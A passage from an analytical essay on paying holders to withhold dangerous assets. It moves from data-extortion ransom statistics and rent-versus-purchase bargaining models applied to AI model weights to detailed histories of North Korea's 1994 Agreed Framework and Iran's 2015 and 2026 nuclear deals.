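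Victims seem to have learned from such cases. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid after the gang Cl0p stole data through an Accellion product in 2021. Veeam, which owns Coveware, reports that the share fell to just under 20% and then to about 2.5% in two campaigns in 2023, and to zero in 2024. The campaign with the 2.5% rate still implies more payers than the Accellion case, about 50 compared with 25 or so, because it hit more than 2,000 organisations.

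Coveware also tracks payments among its own clients. Of those who faced only a threat to publish stolen data, 19% paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, and Coveware's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 15%, a record low. The share among all victims may be different because these companies had hired a specialist. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware as saying that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility".

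Some victims still pay a great deal. In the same quarter of 2026, the median ransom of all kinds was $150,000, but the average was almost $1.9 million, mainly because one group extracted large sums from law firms by threatening to publish their clients' secrets. Like those firms, a government worried about a very dangerous model would have so much to lose that even an unreliable promise might seem worth paying for.

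Paying may also make a victim a target for new attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands* cites a 2024 study by the security company Cybereason, in which 78% of victims who paid suffered a second attack, often by the same criminals. The study counted new attacks, so it is closer to a developer asking for money not to release its next model than to a second demand over the old one. It also can't show that paying caused the second attacks, since companies with weak security are more likely both to pay and to be attacked again.

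### Has anyone held weights to ransom?

There seems to be no public case of a thief demanding money to keep stolen model weights private. The closest case is from May 2026, when a group called TeamPCP stole about 450 code repositories from Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group offered to sell them to a single buyer for no more than $25,000, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish everything free if nobody bought within a week. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, adds that the group promised to delete the files if Mistral paid. The group described the files as internal code for training, testing and running models, and Mistral said they did not include its core code. Neither report mentions a payment.

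In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. According to the company's statement, relayed in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the attacker obtained "incomplete model weights", passwords and datasets for a limited set of accounts. Bloomberg's account, in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), mentions no ransom demand. Fireworks connected the intrusions with a wider series of attacks by criminals who resell stolen access to models, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Reselling access requires no threats, but the breach is a reminder that a developer's weights may be on the machines of a hosting company that has made the payer no promise.

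Criminals have also demanded ransoms for giving weights back. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes an attacker who used an AI agent to deploy software that encrypts saved models and training data. Researchers at the security company Sysdig estimated that rebuilding a model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. A victim can test a decryption key after paying for it, but cannot verify that a thief has deleted every copy. Because weights are easy to copy, the owner can also keep an offline backup, which makes the ransom unnecessary.

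### Dealing with a company or a state

Paying a lawful developer is less risky than the record of criminals suggests. A gang can disband and return under another name, which is harder for a company such as Moonshot that has investors, staff and customers. A government that felt cheated could cut the company off from cloud services or chips, or refuse to deal with it again. The prospect of future payments is also a strong reason to keep the agreement, provided the developer expects to have more models worth paying for.

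States have more to lose than companies but are harder to hold to a contract. No court can make Beijing honour a promise to Washington, and new leaders may not feel bound by their predecessors' bargain. A government can also sell the same restraint more than once, as critics say North Korea has done. The next section examines that charge.

The most important difference is that weights lose their value as a threat sooner. The records stolen from PowerSchool could still frighten schools five months after the theft, because Social Security numbers and medical notes take years to go out of date. Open models are about four months behind the frontier, so a five-month-old frontier model will usually have an open equal, and its developer will have little left to sell.

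### Renting restraint or paying once

A payer can't take the weights away, so it might pay the holder a monthly rent for not releasing them. Harstad compares renting forests with buying them. In the rental version, the payer gives the owner rent for not cutting in one round, and the game continues until the owner cuts. Harstad points out that Norway's agreements with countries such as Brazil and Guyana resemble leases, because Norway pays for each year's avoided deforestation.

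The chance that the payer rents in a given round is b, and c is the chance that the holder releases in a round without rent:

b = (C/p) × (1 − δ)/δ and c = p(1 − δ)/(E(1 − δ) − δp)

The table compares contracts for the earlier example, in which C is 10, E is 100, δ is 0.9 and the two sides have equal bargaining power. The single payment assumes that the buyer takes possession.

| Contract | Price | Chance of payment per round | Chance of release in an unpaid round | Payer's expected loss |
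|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single payment | 55 | 2.5% | 10.9% | 55 |
| Rent of equal value over time | 5.5 a round | 20.2% | 10.9% | 55 |
| Rent negotiated each round | 9.1 a round | 12.2% | 50% | 90.9 |

If the rent is worth the same over time as the single payment, the payer's expected loss doesn't change. But some games with a single payment end with the forest safe, while a rented forest is always lost eventually, after 11 or 12 rounds on average in this example.

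Negotiating the rent each time is much worse for the payer. A holder that sells outright gives up its release value for good, so a low C lowers the price. A holder that rents for one round gives up nothing by agreeing, because it can still publish in the next, while the payer stands to lose the full 100 if the talks fail. The rent rises to 9.1, which would be worth 90.9 if paid for ever. At that price the payer often doesn't pay, and the holder releases the weights after just over two rounds on average.

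Harstad finds that renting is still better when it would be expensive for the payer to guard what it bought, including against a seller who tried to take it back. In this example, renting is better if guarding costs more than about 72, and above 90 no sale price would suit both sides. No amount of spending could secure a copy on the developer's own machines, so for weights the cost is in effect unlimited, and renting is better because a real purchase isn't available.

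Rent does have one clear advantage over a single payment for a promise. Suppose again that C is 10 today and falls evenly to zero over four months. A developer that receives 12 at the start can publish the next day and gain another 10, unless it fears punishment. If it instead receives 3 at the end of each month, the rent still to come at the start of each month is 12, 9, 6 and 3, while publishing would bring 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5, so waiting is always worth more. If the developer publishes anyway, the payer keeps the remaining rent but still suffers the harm.

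Renting also gives the holder a reason to guard its copies. Harstad notes that the owner of a rented forest will protect it to rent it out again. If the rent stopped whenever a copy appeared online, a developer would lose money when a careless employee or an insecure hosting company let the weights leak. This incentive matters most for an open developer, which has less commercial reason than a closed one to protect its weights from theft.

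On the other hand, the holder can raise its price at each renewal. If the model turned out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, or defenders were slow to fix their software, the holder could ask for more in the second month than in the first. A contract that fixed the rent for the whole four months would prevent this, but the holder would have to trust the payer for longer. In an example from Harstad, villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars, received little of it, and killed as many as 900 of the animals. A payer of monthly rent would also be tempted to default in the last month, because no later restraint depends on that payment.

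Recurring payments to keep one model private end when another developer publishes an equivalent model. If a payer made such payments to every developer able to do that, all the models would stay private and dangerous to release, so the payer would have to keep renewing the payments until a newcomer published one.

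## North Korea and the 1994 Agreed Framework

Critics who say that North Korea sold the same restraint twice are referring mainly to its nuclear complex at Yongbyon, where a small reactor produced fuel from which technicians could separate plutonium for bombs. Foreign governments paid North Korea to stop work there in 1994 and again in 2007. Between the two deals, it also asked for money to let Americans inspect a tunnel, and for much more to stop selling missiles. There are enough records of what each side promised and delivered to examine whether the first payment led to the later demands.

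### From a withdrawal notice to a bargain

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. *Nuclear Bargaining* (Reardon 2010), a dissertation on rewards and threats in nuclear diplomacy, reports that the Soviet Union had offered it four light-water reactors for joining, power reactors whose fuel is harder to use for weapons than that of the Yongbyon type, and then failed to supply them. So North Korea did not get what it was promised in its first deal for nuclear restraint. In 1992 it accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea and cancelled that year's joint military exercise with the South.

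The inspectors soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had separated more than it admitted. They asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. According to Reardon, the uncertainty was valuable to North Korea. The Americans would have offered less for a deal, and had less to fear from attacking, if inspectors had shown that it lacked enough plutonium for a bomb. They would have demanded more if inspectors had shown that it had enough.

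On March 12, 1993, North Korea gave the required 90 days' notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. By 1994 the United States was building up its forces in the region and had plans to bomb the Yongbyon reactor. Reardon notes that the Americans saw the build-up as a defensive response to North Korean threats, while the North Koreans saw it as extortion. The two sides signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994.

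| Promise | Record to the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea stops its 5-megawatt reactor and work on two larger ones | Kept for eight years |
| North Korea stores its spent fuel under inspection and separates no plutonium from it | Kept for eight years |
| North Korea takes steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that bars uranium enrichment | Began a secret enrichment programme in the mid or late 1990s |
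| The United States arranges two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Construction of the first reactor itself began in August 2002 |
| The United States arranges 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor runs | Arrived, often late, until December 2002 |
| Both sides move towards normal political and economic relations | Washington eased some sanctions in June 2000, but there were no full diplomatic relations |

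Under the agreement, each side held back what the other most wanted. North Korea was to receive oil for each year that its plants stayed shut, and the new reactors, which were worth more, at the end. It did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until the first new reactor was ready to receive its key nuclear parts, and it did not have to dismantle anything until the new reactors were complete.

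### Who paid, and how late

The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build the reactors and deliver the oil. By 1999 the reactors had an estimated cost of $4.6 billion. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, South Korea had pledged 70% of the actual cost and Japan was to lend $1 billion. The United States had promised only to find funding for the remaining $400 million or so. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) had likewise promised only to use the full powers of his office to "facilitate arrangements" for the reactors and the interim energy.

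The reactors were also a smaller gift than their $4.6 billion price, because North Korea was to repay KEDO over 20 years without interest. If lenders would otherwise have charged 5%, an interest-free loan of that size, repaid in equal instalments, is worth about $1.7 billion to the borrower. To a borrower that never meant to repay, it would have been worth the full $4.6 billion.

Republicans who opposed the deal won control of Congress soon after the signing. The administration paid for the first oil from Defense Department emergency funds, and from 1996 Congress appropriated money, but not always enough. By 1999 KEDO had missed its October deadline for the oil two years in a row. Reardon blames the deal's design, which gave nobody in Washington a reason to defend the payments because South Korean and Japanese firms would supply the reactors and no American interest group gained from the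 oil. He recommends packages that enrich a domestic industry or agency. That would make a payer more reliable, but it would also create a lobby for continued payment, as the World Bank's purchases of HFC-23 credits suggest.

Clinton administration officials reportedly accepted the plan because they expected the North Korean government to collapse before the reactors were finished, and North Korean officials suspected this. If a payer hopes to avoid the last payment, it has little reason to make the earlier ones quickly.

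*U.S. Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin 2006) puts American aid since 1995 at just over $1.1 billion, about 60% of it food and 40% energy aid through KEDO. The energy aid was roughly $440 million, or $55 million for each year of the freeze. KEDO had also spent $1.5 billion on the reactor project when it suspended work in December 2003, and cancelled the project in May 2006. If the energy aid and reactor spending do not overlap, the payers spent about $1.9 billion. North Korea received the oil but no electricity from the reactors.

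### The second route to a bomb

In 1998 American officials told Congress that North Korea had committed no fundamental violation of the agreement. Joel Wit, who coordinated its implementation at the State Department, has since said that officials knew from that year that North Korea was cheating on enriched uranium.

In October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted the North Koreans about the programme in Pyongyang. The Americans believed that the North Koreans had admitted to it, but they denied having done so. In November the CIA reported "clear evidence" that North Korea had begun building a centrifuge plant, which could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year when complete. Some outside experts thought that the equipment North Korea had imported did not prove that it was building a plant on that scale.

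The consortium halted the oil shipments in December 2002. North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty on January 10, 2003, declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and tested one on October 9, 2006.

The Agreed Framework froze specific plants that made plutonium but covered uranium enrichment only indirectly, through North Korea's promise to take steps on the 1992 denuclearization declaration. This closed one route to a bomb but left North Korea able to develop another in secret. A contract to withhold a single AI model would similarly leave the developer able to release a different one.

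### Charging to look inside a tunnel

One of the new demands for money concerned a site at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. Satellites had photographed tunnels there that were dug by the military crew that built the Yongbyon complex. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, some analysts judged from the excavated soil that the site could hide a reactor. In late 1998 some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the oil because of the tunnels and a missile that North Korea had fired over Japan that August. The Clinton administration needed to see inside the tunnels to save the freeze.

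In December 1998 North Korea asked for $300 million in exchange for access to a suspect site. In February 1999, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*, it demanded a million tonnes of grain instead. On March 16 the two sides agreed that North Korea would admit an American team in May and allow later visits, and that the United States would sponsor a project to improve potato growing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* records the official American position that Washington would not pay for access and gave food only on humanitarian grounds. It also notes press reports of a confidential document promising 500,000 tonnes of food in exchange for the inspection.

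The timing makes the official position hard to accept in full. On May 17 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced 400,000 tonnes of food, and the inspectors began work the next day. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the March settlement included an American signal of more food aid. NTI, relying on Korean magazine reports, values the 600,000 tonnes of food that North Korea received after the inspection at about $300 million, the amount North Korea had first asked for.

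North Korea was suffering a famine, and the United States had given it 500,000 tonnes of food in 1998. If the United States would have given the same amount again without any inspection, the visit brought North Korea an extra 100,000 tonnes, worth about $50 million at NTI's price. The inspection could therefore have cost the United States anything from a potato project alone to $300 million, depending on how much food it would have sent anyway.

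The team found what the U.S. Department of State called "an extensive, empty tunnel complex" and no basis for concluding that North Korea had broken the agreement. A second visit in May 2000 confirmed this. Sceptics pointed to extra traffic at the site before the first visit and suspected that North Korea had removed equipment. The State Department's spokesman replied that construction was not far enough along for anyone to expect equipment other than diggers.

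This is hard to call extortion in the ordinary sense, since North Korea did not threaten to do anything. It charged for relieving a suspicion, which it could do because Congress had made the oil depend on an answer. Anyone with a secret could try this. An AI company could let rumours spread about a model's abilities and charge a worried government to inspect it, and the government would learn only after paying whether it had bought anything. The Americans did get one useful thing in the settlement, the right to return, but they would have done better to secure the right to visit suspect sites in the 1994 agreement, when they still had two reactors to offer in exchange.

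### A billion dollars a year for missiles

In June 1998, six months before it asked for money at Kumchang-ri, North Korea openly said that it exported missiles and would stop if the United States lifted its embargo and compensated it for the lost sales. By early 1999 the press had reported a demand for $3 billion over three years, and in July 2000 the demand was still $1 billion a year.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seeks to Curb Asian Missile Sales* (2000) cites American experts who valued North Korea's missile trade at no less than $100 million a year. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update 2000* (2000), from a group that tracks weapons exports, gives a State Department estimate of nearly $1 billion over the previous decade, which is about the same annual rate. North Korea's demand for $1 billion a year was therefore about ten times its release value, and roughly $900 million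 of it would have been rent. By the formula for splitting a bargain, two equally strong parties would settle on that price only if the missile sales did the United States about $1.9 billion of harm a year.

By the baseline test, North Korea's demand for cash to stop selling missiles was still an offer, because it was already selling them to Iran, Syria and others and would have continued without payment. Robert Einhorn, the American negotiator, used the moral baseline instead. Wagner's *U.S.-North Korea Missile, Terrorism Talks Resume* quotes him as refusing cash for "stopping what it shouldn't be doing in the first place". But in the transcript in Washington File's *Einhorn Press Conference on N. Korea Missile Talks* (2000), he offered step-by-step economic normalisation, which he said would bring North Korea "tangible benefits", and he did not rule out aid.

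According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., North Korea Meet on Missiles; Japan, S. Korea Press on Defense*, North Korea objected in 1998 that Washington already owed it an easing of sanctions under the Agreed Framework. On that view, the Americans were asking for something more in return for a concession that North Korea had already earned with the plutonium freeze.

The talks ended in November 2000 without an agreement. That August, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, had reportedly acknowledged to South Korean media executives that his country sold missiles to Iran and Syria. By refusing to pay, the United States avoided a large payment and a bad precedent but did not reduce the exports, as one would expect when the seller has other paying customers.

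### Buying the shutdown again

After the Agreed Framework collapsed, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the United States and North Korea in the Six-Party Talks. A preliminary accord in September 2005 called on North Korea to dismantle all its nuclear facilities, not just the plants named in the Agreed Framework. North Korea conducted its nuclear test a year later.

American aid fell to zero in 2006. Manyin and Nikitin (2009) report in *Assistance to North Korea* that the Bush administration resumed energy aid in autumn 2007, when the United States and others began sending fuel oil in return for North Korea freezing and disabling its plutonium facilities. In June 2008 Washington started to lift its restrictions on North Korea under the Trading with the Enemy Act and to take the country off its list of governments that sponsor terrorism. North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, welcomed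 these steps in *DPRK Foreign Ministry's Spokesman on U.S. Lifting of Major Economic Sanctions*. The talks broke down in 2009.

In May 2009 Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, told a security conference in Singapore that North Korea created crises and then made others pay to restore the previous situation. "I'm tired of buying the same horse twice," he said, according to the Associated Press.

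As Gates said, governments paid twice to stop plutonium production at Yongbyon. But the first payment was like rent, and they stopped paying it in December 2002. A tenant who stops paying, moves out and later returns has to pay again, but the landlord hasn't sold the house twice. Whether this comparison is fair depends on who first broke the 1994 deal. If the deal covered enrichment, North Korea's enrichment programme justified stopping the oil shipments. Either way, the Americans were behind with the reactors and sanctions relief.

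The second purchase does not look like a larger ransom prompted by the first success. Total American aid since 1995 rose from just over $1.1 billion in October 2006 to just over $1.2 billion in April 2009, so the new round cost Washington at most about $200 million, including food. Other governments also sent oil, and the value of the sanctions relief is hard to estimate. North Korea promised more than in 1994, because a disabled plant takes longer to restart than a frozen one, but it had less to offer because it already had bombs. Volpe notes that North Korea was reluctant to disable the programme in 2007 and attributes this to how far the programme had advanced by then.

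Gates repeated the phrase in Beijing in January 2011, this time about a cycle of military provocation and repair (Garamone 2011, *Gates*). In the previous year North Korea had torpedoed a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and shelled an island, killing four people. Gates wanted North Korea to show that it was serious before any talks, and suggested a moratorium on missile and nuclear tests. North Korea had confirmed a missile-test moratorium in June 2000, one day after the United States eased some sanctions. Gates was now asking for a similar step before offering anything.

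### The case that North Korea was trading

Some scholars think North Korea kept its side of the bargain while the other side kept its own, and stopped when the other side stopped. Reardon, who makes much of this case, finds that rewards produced every important North Korean concession of the period (the inspections in 1992, the suspended withdrawal in 1993 and the freeze in 1994) and that threats produced escalation. The moratorium of June 2000 also fits this pattern. So does North Korea's warning in May 1998 that it would resume nuclear work if it did not get the reactors, since KEDO had done little more than break ground by then.

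The freeze also halted work on two unfinished reactors that could have made enough plutonium for several bombs a year. If "several" means three, and the reactors would have run for the last four of the eight years without the deal, the freeze prevented a dozen bombs, at a cost of about $160 million each counting everything spent on oil and replacement reactors. The true number could be much lower. North Korea did not resume work on the two reactors after 2002, when it was free to, so perhaps it would have struggled to finish them anyway, though eight idle years may also have ruined them.

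Under Reardon's test, which is close to the baseline test, a threat is extortion only if the threatener would prefer not to carry it out even if the other side refuses. North Korea had built its reactor and separated plutonium before anyone offered it oil, and it presumably wanted a bomb for its own safety, so by this test the 1994 deal was an exchange, not extortion.

North Korea's secret enrichment programme, which critics treat as the best proof of bad faith, is in one respect evidence against extortion, because a government can't collect money for stopping something nobody knows about. An extortionist would have advertised the centrifuges, as North Korea advertised its missile sales. Hiding them makes more sense for a government that wanted the weapon, or wanted insurance in case the promised reactors never came. It might also have been saving them for a later sale, and the evidence does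 not exclude that. In any of these cases it was cheating on the 1992 declaration, but cheating and extortion need different remedies. Closer monitoring helps against a cheat but does little against an extortionist, who wants to be noticed.

The argument from reciprocity is weakest on the missile demand. A government that only wanted compensation would have asked for about $100 million a year, but North Korea asked for $1 billion. It also tried to charge $300 million for access to the Kumchang-ri site, which turned out to be an empty tunnel. Neither demand replaced something the Americans had failed to deliver. North Korea seems to have discovered what its rivals feared and been testing how much they would pay.

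### Did any other state copy the tactic?

Critics of the 1994 deal usually argue that other governments, seeing North Korea win reactors and oil by threatening to build a bomb, might start programmes of their own in order to be bought off. Those governments could read the terms, because the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated the text to all its member states within two weeks (IAEA, *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, 1994).

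But states had used this tactic long before the deal. Volpe finds that Italy played up the prospect of going nuclear in the 1960s to get more military help from the United States, and that Japan and Pakistan also bargained with their programmes before 1994. Reardon shows that Libya, the most plausible later imitator, was signalling by the end of 1992, nearly two years before the Agreed Framework, that it would trade away its weapons programmes. The United States refused because it first wanted to settle the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and serious talks began only in 1999. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 for better relations with the West. Iran's programme, covered in a later section, dates from the 1980s.

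The Agreed Framework could still have had a smaller effect. Libya ran its first centrifuges in 2000, after its early offers had failed and after North Korea had been paid, so it may have learned that it needed something more substantial to sell. Dates alone can't settle this. Better evidence would be records of officials discussing North Korea's terms when they decided to start or speed up a programme, a demand modelled on those terms, or a programme that a government offered for sale as soon as it became visible and dropped for a price close to its cost. Reardon found no evidence that the deal had encouraged extortion, but he warns against drawing general conclusions about moral hazard from a handful of cases.

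A decade without imitators would be only weak evidence that the 1994 deal had not encouraged any. Suppose that one state per decade would otherwise start a nuclear programme in order to sell it, and that the deal doubled the rate to two. If such decisions are independent, there is still a 14% chance that no state would do so in the next ten years, compared with 37% if the deal had no effect. Seeing no imitators in that time would therefore favour "no effect" by less than three to one.

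Reardon's theoretical argument is stronger than his cases. A state that starts a nuclear programme in the hope of payment, like a company that builds a model for the same reason, has to expect to gain more than it spends. North Korea received about $55 million a year in energy aid, an unfinished construction site and a threat of bombing. Few governments would take on a nuclear programme for that, and very few of those technically able to build a bomb have tried, even for security. On this view, the poor delivery of the promised benefits may have discouraged imitators, though it also helped to destroy the deal.

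This reassurance applies less well to AI developers. A nuclear programme takes many years and invites attack, whereas a laboratory with a finished closed model needs only to announce that it plans to release the weights. The North Korean evidence therefore can't show that paying a developer to withhold weights would attract as few imitators.

The evidence on repeat demands is better and applies more easily to AI weights. North Korea did ask for more, but mostly in return for things the first agreement had left out, such as missiles, access to an unlisted site and, later, disablement instead of a freeze. It sold only the Yongbyon shutdown twice, and only after payments under the first agreement had stopped. A payer dealing with a single developer should therefore worry less about being asked to pay again for the same weights than about what the developer builds next and whether the payer's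 own legislature will still fund the payments in the third year.

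## Iran and sanctions relief, 2015 to 2026

The governments that paid North Korea gave it oil and food and began building it a power station. Iran's main benefit for limiting its nuclear programme was permission to sell its own oil and spend its own money abroad. Foreign governments had taken that permission away largely because of the programme, so they could compare the deal with Iran's position before sanctions and describe it as the end of a punishment. Critics compared it with Iran's position under sanctions and called it a reward.

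### Lifting a penalty or paying a reward

Suppose sanctions cost a state 10 a year. Other governments impose them when it starts a nuclear programme and lift them four years later, when it stops. The state has lost 40 plus the cost of the programme, and lifting the sanctions only restores the position it would have had if it had never started. Other states have no reason to copy it. If the governments had imposed no sanctions and had paid it 10 a year for stopping, it might have come out ahead, and others might well copy it. Lifting a penalty that a state brought on itself therefore gives it no net gain from having started, and in principle causes no moral hazard.

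A state already under sanctions is deciding whether to continue its programme, and for that decision 10 a year in relief is worth as much as 10 a year in cash. Critics of the Iran deal also measured from the eve of the agreement, and from that starting point relief looks like a payment. Judging whether the deal tempts other states to start a programme requires measuring from earlier, before sanctions.

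Sanctions relief can still reward a state by giving it something it would have lacked without a nuclear programme to trade. This happens if governments also lift sanctions they imposed for other reasons, such as support for terrorism, or if the state keeps a capability that others had told it to give up. Iran gained in the second way in 2015, because the deal let it keep enriching uranium after the UN Security Council had repeatedly demanded that it stop.

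Sanctions relief is also easier to deliver than oil. The Clinton administration needed money from Congress every year to pay North Korea, whereas President Obama could waive most of the relevant American sanctions on his own authority, and his successor could restore them just as easily.

### What the 2015 deal exchanged

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors (a bomb needs about 90%), and would keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years it would run only about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce one bomb's worth of material, up from two or three months. IAEA inspectors could monitor the enrichment plants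 continuously, and a set procedure, which the Americans had lacked at Kumchang-ri, would settle disputes over suspect sites within 24 days.

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. Relief began on January 16, 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and dismantled its extra centrifuges.

The money released was Iran's own, and estimates of the amount varied widely. Opponents often spoke of $150 billion. The US Treasury thought Iran would be able to use a little more than $50 billion, because the rest was committed to projects with China or tied up in loans unlikely to be repaid. Iran's central bank put the usable sum nearer $30 billion.

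The payers also wanted a way to take the relief back. Under a procedure called snapback, any government in the deal could report a serious Iranian breach to the Security Council. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the UN sanctions lifted, or they would return. A permanent member such as Russia can normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only block relief, so Russia could not shield Iran. Iran had a much weaker safeguard, a clause stating that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own promises.

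### The $1.7 billion of January 2016

On January 17, 2016, the day after sanctions relief began, Obama announced that the United States would pay Iran $1.7 billion to settle a claim over $400 million that Iran had paid before its 1979 revolution for American weapons that never arrived. The other $1.3 billion was interest, about 4% a year over 37 years. That same weekend, Iran released several American prisoners, and the United States granted clemency to seven Iranians. In August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the first $400 million had been flown to Tehran in cash. The State Department then acknowledged that it had held the money back until the Americans had left Iran.

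Whether this was a ransom depends on what Iran would have received anyway. Its claim was before a tribunal in The Hague, and the administration argued that the tribunal might have awarded more. If so, the United States paid nothing for the prisoners beyond what it already owed. But when a debtor withholds payment until the creditor frees a hostage, it still shows that holding hostages gets debts paid faster. Other governments and kidnappers could see the plane and the released prisoners more easily than they could judge the legal merits of a claim from the 1970s. Iran detained more Americans afterwards, but it had also done so before, so the later arrests are weak evidence that the payment encouraged them.

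The United States again used Iranian money in a prisoner exchange in September 2023, when it allowed $6 billion in oil revenue to move from South Korea to Qatar for purchases of food and medicine. Iran freed the prisoners, but a month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American and Qatari officials agreed to keep the money out of Iran's reach.

### From withdrawal to war

President Trump left the 2015 deal on May 8, 2018, and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying with the deal's limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's allied militias. Two weeks later his secretary of state listed 12 demands, most of them on subjects outside the deal.

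Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the cap on its stockpile and then the one on enrichment. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. By June 2025 inspectors estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States joined by bombing enrichment sites.

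Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and UN sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them. As its designers intended, no veto could stop snapback, but it punished Iran for breaches that began only after the United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Iran struck back at targets that included Gulf states, and its attacks on ships closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April, and on June 17 the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that was supposed to end the war and lead to a nuclear deal within 60 days.

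### What the June 2026 memorandum offered

In the text in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), the first steps mostly concern the war and the economy. The United States was to lift its naval blockade, allow Iranian oil exports and make Iran's frozen funds usable, and Iran was to let ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Talks on everything else, including uranium, would start only once those steps had begun. This reversed the order of 2015, when Iran had to act before relief began.

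| | 2015 deal | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | No more than 3.67% for 15 years | No change to the programme for now; limits left to the final deal |
| Stockpile | No more than 300 kg for 15 years | Dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision, at a minimum; schedule left to the final deal |
| Sanctions relief | Mainly nuclear-related sanctions, after inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps | Oil waivers at once; all sanctions as part of the final deal |
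| Other money | Access to frozen assets | Access to frozen assets, and a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran |
| If a side breaks it | UN sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council votes otherwise | A monitoring body still to be set up |

On paper, this was much more generous than the 2015 deal. It would have ended sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme, which counts as a reward by the earlier argument. The reconstruction plan promised new money, but nobody had agreed to provide it. According to Financial Express' *US mulls working with Qatar to release $6 billion*, Trump ruled out an American contribution, and Vice President JD Vance pointed to Gulf states, which Iran had recently bombed, as possible funders.

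The Strait of Hormuz is harder to classify. Ships passed freely before the war, so the Americans were buying back something they used to have for nothing, and they got only 60 days of passage free of charge. That resembles extortion if the baseline is the world before February 28. But Iran closed the strait in response to an attack, and few governments would keep a shipping lane open for a country that was bombing them.

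The two sides disagreed almost at once about what the memorandum meant. The United States had agreed to allow oil sales until sanctions ended. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, allowed them through August 21 (*Issuance of Iran-related General License*, 2026). *OFAC's General License X and the easing of Iran energy sanctions* (2026), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, calls this the first substantive relief for Iran's energy sector since 2016.

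The frozen funds caused a bigger dispute. Bloomberg's *Iran Says $12 Billion to Be Unfrozen Ahead of Rubio’s Gulf Tour* reports that an Iranian deputy foreign minister described two instalments of $6 billion each, and that Vance said Iran would spend what it received on American soy, wheat and corn. The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026) notes that Washington had not confirmed the deal. The memorandum let Iran's central bank choose who got paid, which is hard to reconcile with Vance's statement.

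American officials called the arrangement "pay-for-performance" and, according to Financial Express, insisted that no frozen money would move until Iran carried out its commitments. One told reporters that the agreement gave Washington "a dial" for increasing relief as Iran's behaviour improved (KQ2, *US releases official agreement with Iran*, 2026). No written terms set out which behaviour would earn more relief, or how much.

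### Sixteen days of oil sales

About a week after the signing, according to The Indian Express' *US-Iran war*, Iran fired on ships that were avoiding its control of the strait by using a route along the coast of Oman. The United States retaliated, and on June 28 Iran attacked Bahrain and Kuwait. According to AP's *Iran’s president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026), Iran's president announced the next day that Qatar would release $6 billion, but American officials said no frozen assets had moved.

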